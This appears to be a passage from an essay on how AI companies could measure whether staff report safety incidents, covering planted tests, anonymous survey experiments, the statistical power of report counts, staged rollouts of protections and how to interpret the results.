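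Many companies already send staff fake phishing emails, but a fake safety incident carries more risk. Engineers who fall for one may waste a night investigating or shut down important work, and they may dismiss the next real warning as another exercise. The company should tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, and a duty officer should be allowed to tell people at once that an incident is a test if anyone takes disruptive action. The company should also keep the results out of performance reviews, because punishing someone who missed a planted incident would make staff fear the reporting system. It also has to exclude planted incidents from its ordinary count.

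The most important events are the hardest to plant. A fake message from an executive ordering a team to skip a test would show whether anyone objects, but it would deceive people about their own jobs and could frighten those who complied. At a company where staff already believe that colleagues lost their jobs over safety, it might destroy any remaining trust.

Invented scenarios are safer for this purpose. In an anonymous survey, half the staff could read that a colleague had switched off a monitor during a test, and the other half that a vice-president had done so. The scenarios would otherwise be identical, and everyone would say whether they would report it. If 60% said they would report the colleague and 45% the vice-president, the 15-point gap would be an estimate of how much seniority deters reporting. With 200 people in each half, the gap would be about three standard errors, so chance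 would be unlikely to explain it.

People often don't do what they say they would, and most will probably overstate their courage. The difference between two versions is more reliable than either percentage if people exaggerate about equally in both. Staff also have to believe that the survey is anonymous. The NRC's draft recommends that an organisation independent of the group being surveyed run the survey and promise to protect identities, and that the workforce see the results.

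### How many reports a test needs

Small counts are the main practical obstacle. Suppose a company receives 16 reports one year and 25 the next, a rise of 56%. If reports arrive independently, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 16 + 25, or about 6.4. The difference of 9 is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. Reports often cluster, because several people may report the same incident. If that doubles the variance, the difference is only about one standard error.

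Comparing companies is even less promising. With seven companies, a correlation between culture and reporting has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A study needs about 114 teams or other units to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, the strongest that Howell and colleagues found with staff opinions. A few large AI companies could supply that many teams.

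Comparing teams within one company makes differences in reporting easier to attribute to local managers, because the teams share a reporting form, a set of definitions and a legal department. In *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, Probst (2015) found that among 1,238 employees in 33 organisations, supervisors' enforcement of safety predicted how many accidents went unreported more consistently than the climate of the whole organisation did. However, comparing teams cannot detect the effect of a chief executive whom every team fears equally.

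Teams also produce very few formal reports. At NAVEX's median rate, a team of ten would file one about every six years. With counts that low, random variation obscures real differences between teams and weakens any correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.26 and teams' true reporting rates typically differ from the average by half. If the average team files ten reports during the study, the observed correlation falls to about 0.22 and the study needs about 160 teams. With an average of one report per team, the correlation falls to 0.12 and the study needs nearly 600 teams. Researchers would therefore have to include concerns raised in tickets and launch reviews, counted by the same rules for every team.

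The other option is to follow the same teams before and after a change in protection, such as a new promise of confidentiality. The table shows how many reports the earlier period must contain for an 80% chance of detecting a change, if both periods are equally long and reports arrive independently.

| Change in reports | Reports needed in the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Up 20% | About 430 |
| Doubled | About 23 |
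| Tripled, as with Danish losses of separation | About 7 |

At NAVEX's median rate, a company with 5,000 staff would receive about 80 reports a year, or nine or ten in six weeks. That is enough to detect a tripling, but not enough to reliably detect a doubling. Only 6.6% of the reports in NAVEX's data concern health and safety, so only about five of the 80 would. Counting reports over a short period keeps the models in testing roughly constant, which a fair comparison requires, but the formal channel alone will rarely produce enough safety reports in that time.

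Measuring capture rates takes fewer staff reports but a larger audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%, auditors would need to find about 160 events before the change and 160 after it. For a rise from 30% to 60%, about 40 events in each period would be enough.

Other changes can easily interfere with this kind of comparison. *Learning in radiation oncology* followed one hospital department that introduced a new reporting system. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of staff who were comfortable or very comfortable with reporting rose from 57% to 75%, and more of them filed reports. But the department had changed the software and trained its staff at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from greater trust.

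Published figures for hotline reports in Europe are inconsistent, which makes the trend hard to measure. ASIS reports that the median for organisations based in Europe rose from 0.53 to 0.63 reports per 100 employees between 2022 and 2023, possibly because of the EU's whistleblower directive. That explanation fits the one exception, the United Kingdom, which the directive does not cover. But NAVEX (2025) gives Europe's 2023 figure as 0.49, rising to 0.67 in 2024. The two figures for 2023 differ by 0.14, which is more than the 0.10 rise ASIS reports. NAVEX may have changed which organisations it included or how it grouped them. Researchers at an AI company should follow a fixed list of teams so that changes in the sample don't distort the trend.

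The most convincing design would introduce the change in stages. A company could randomly choose half of its teams to get the new protection first, then compare the change in that half with the change in the other. A new model, a press scandal or the usual October peak in hotline reports would affect both halves, while the protection would directly affect only one. This design needs about four times as many reports in total as a simple before-and-after comparison, and news of the protection may spread to the teams still waiting. A company also cannot phase in rights that the law already gives everyone, or fairly leave half its staff open to punishment for six months. It could phase in extras such as training, a separate team to receive reports, or a guaranteed reply within a week.

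### Which results would count for or against it

Researchers should decide in advance how they will interpret each pattern. In the anonymous survey listed in the table, staff report whether they could raise a concern safely.

| Reports | Capture rate | Staff survey | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Better | Supports the prediction |
| Down | Up | Better | Culture has improved and events have fallen, so the simple count misleads |
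| Up | No change | No change | More is going wrong |
| No change or down | No change or down | Better | Counts against the prediction |
| Near zero | Near zero | Few staff know of the channel | The channel is unused |

The first pattern would be much stronger evidence if most of the extra reports were of near misses, more of the reports concerned senior decisions, and the rise came first in the teams that got the protection first. A company could raise the number of reports, and even the capture rate, merely by publicising its hotline, but this would be less likely to narrow the gap between the colleague and the vice-president in the survey scenario.

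The fourth pattern would be the strongest evidence against the prediction, especially if it appeared at several companies. It would mean that staff felt safer but reported no larger a share of events. Defenders of the prediction could reply that the survey was wrong, and they might be right about one survey. The prediction would be harder to defend if planted events also went unreported.

A result that is not statistically significant should not, by itself, count for or against the prediction. If a study of 30 teams finds a correlation of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.44, which includes both no correlation and one stronger than that found in English hospitals. To count against the prediction, a study would need an interval narrow enough to rule out any correlation large enough to matter, and the researchers should decide how large that is before the study begins.

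The last row of the table is easy to mistake for safety. *Trust but verify*, a study of male circumcision clinics in Zimbabwe, compared the forms that six sites were meant to use to record complications. Over the three months, only one site's forms matched, and they matched because they all showed zero complications. When researchers checked patients directly across the six sites, they found a higher rate of complications than the routine reports showed, and estimated that the sites might have missed about 3,400 in three years.

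An AI company with no reports should therefore check whether staff know about the channel and whether an audit finds events they could have reported. It should also search chat and tickets for the same events. If engineers raised most of them there and someone fixed them, the formal channel is unused because people have an easier route, and the company may have a good safety culture. If the events appear only in the audit, staff are missing them or keeping quiet about them.
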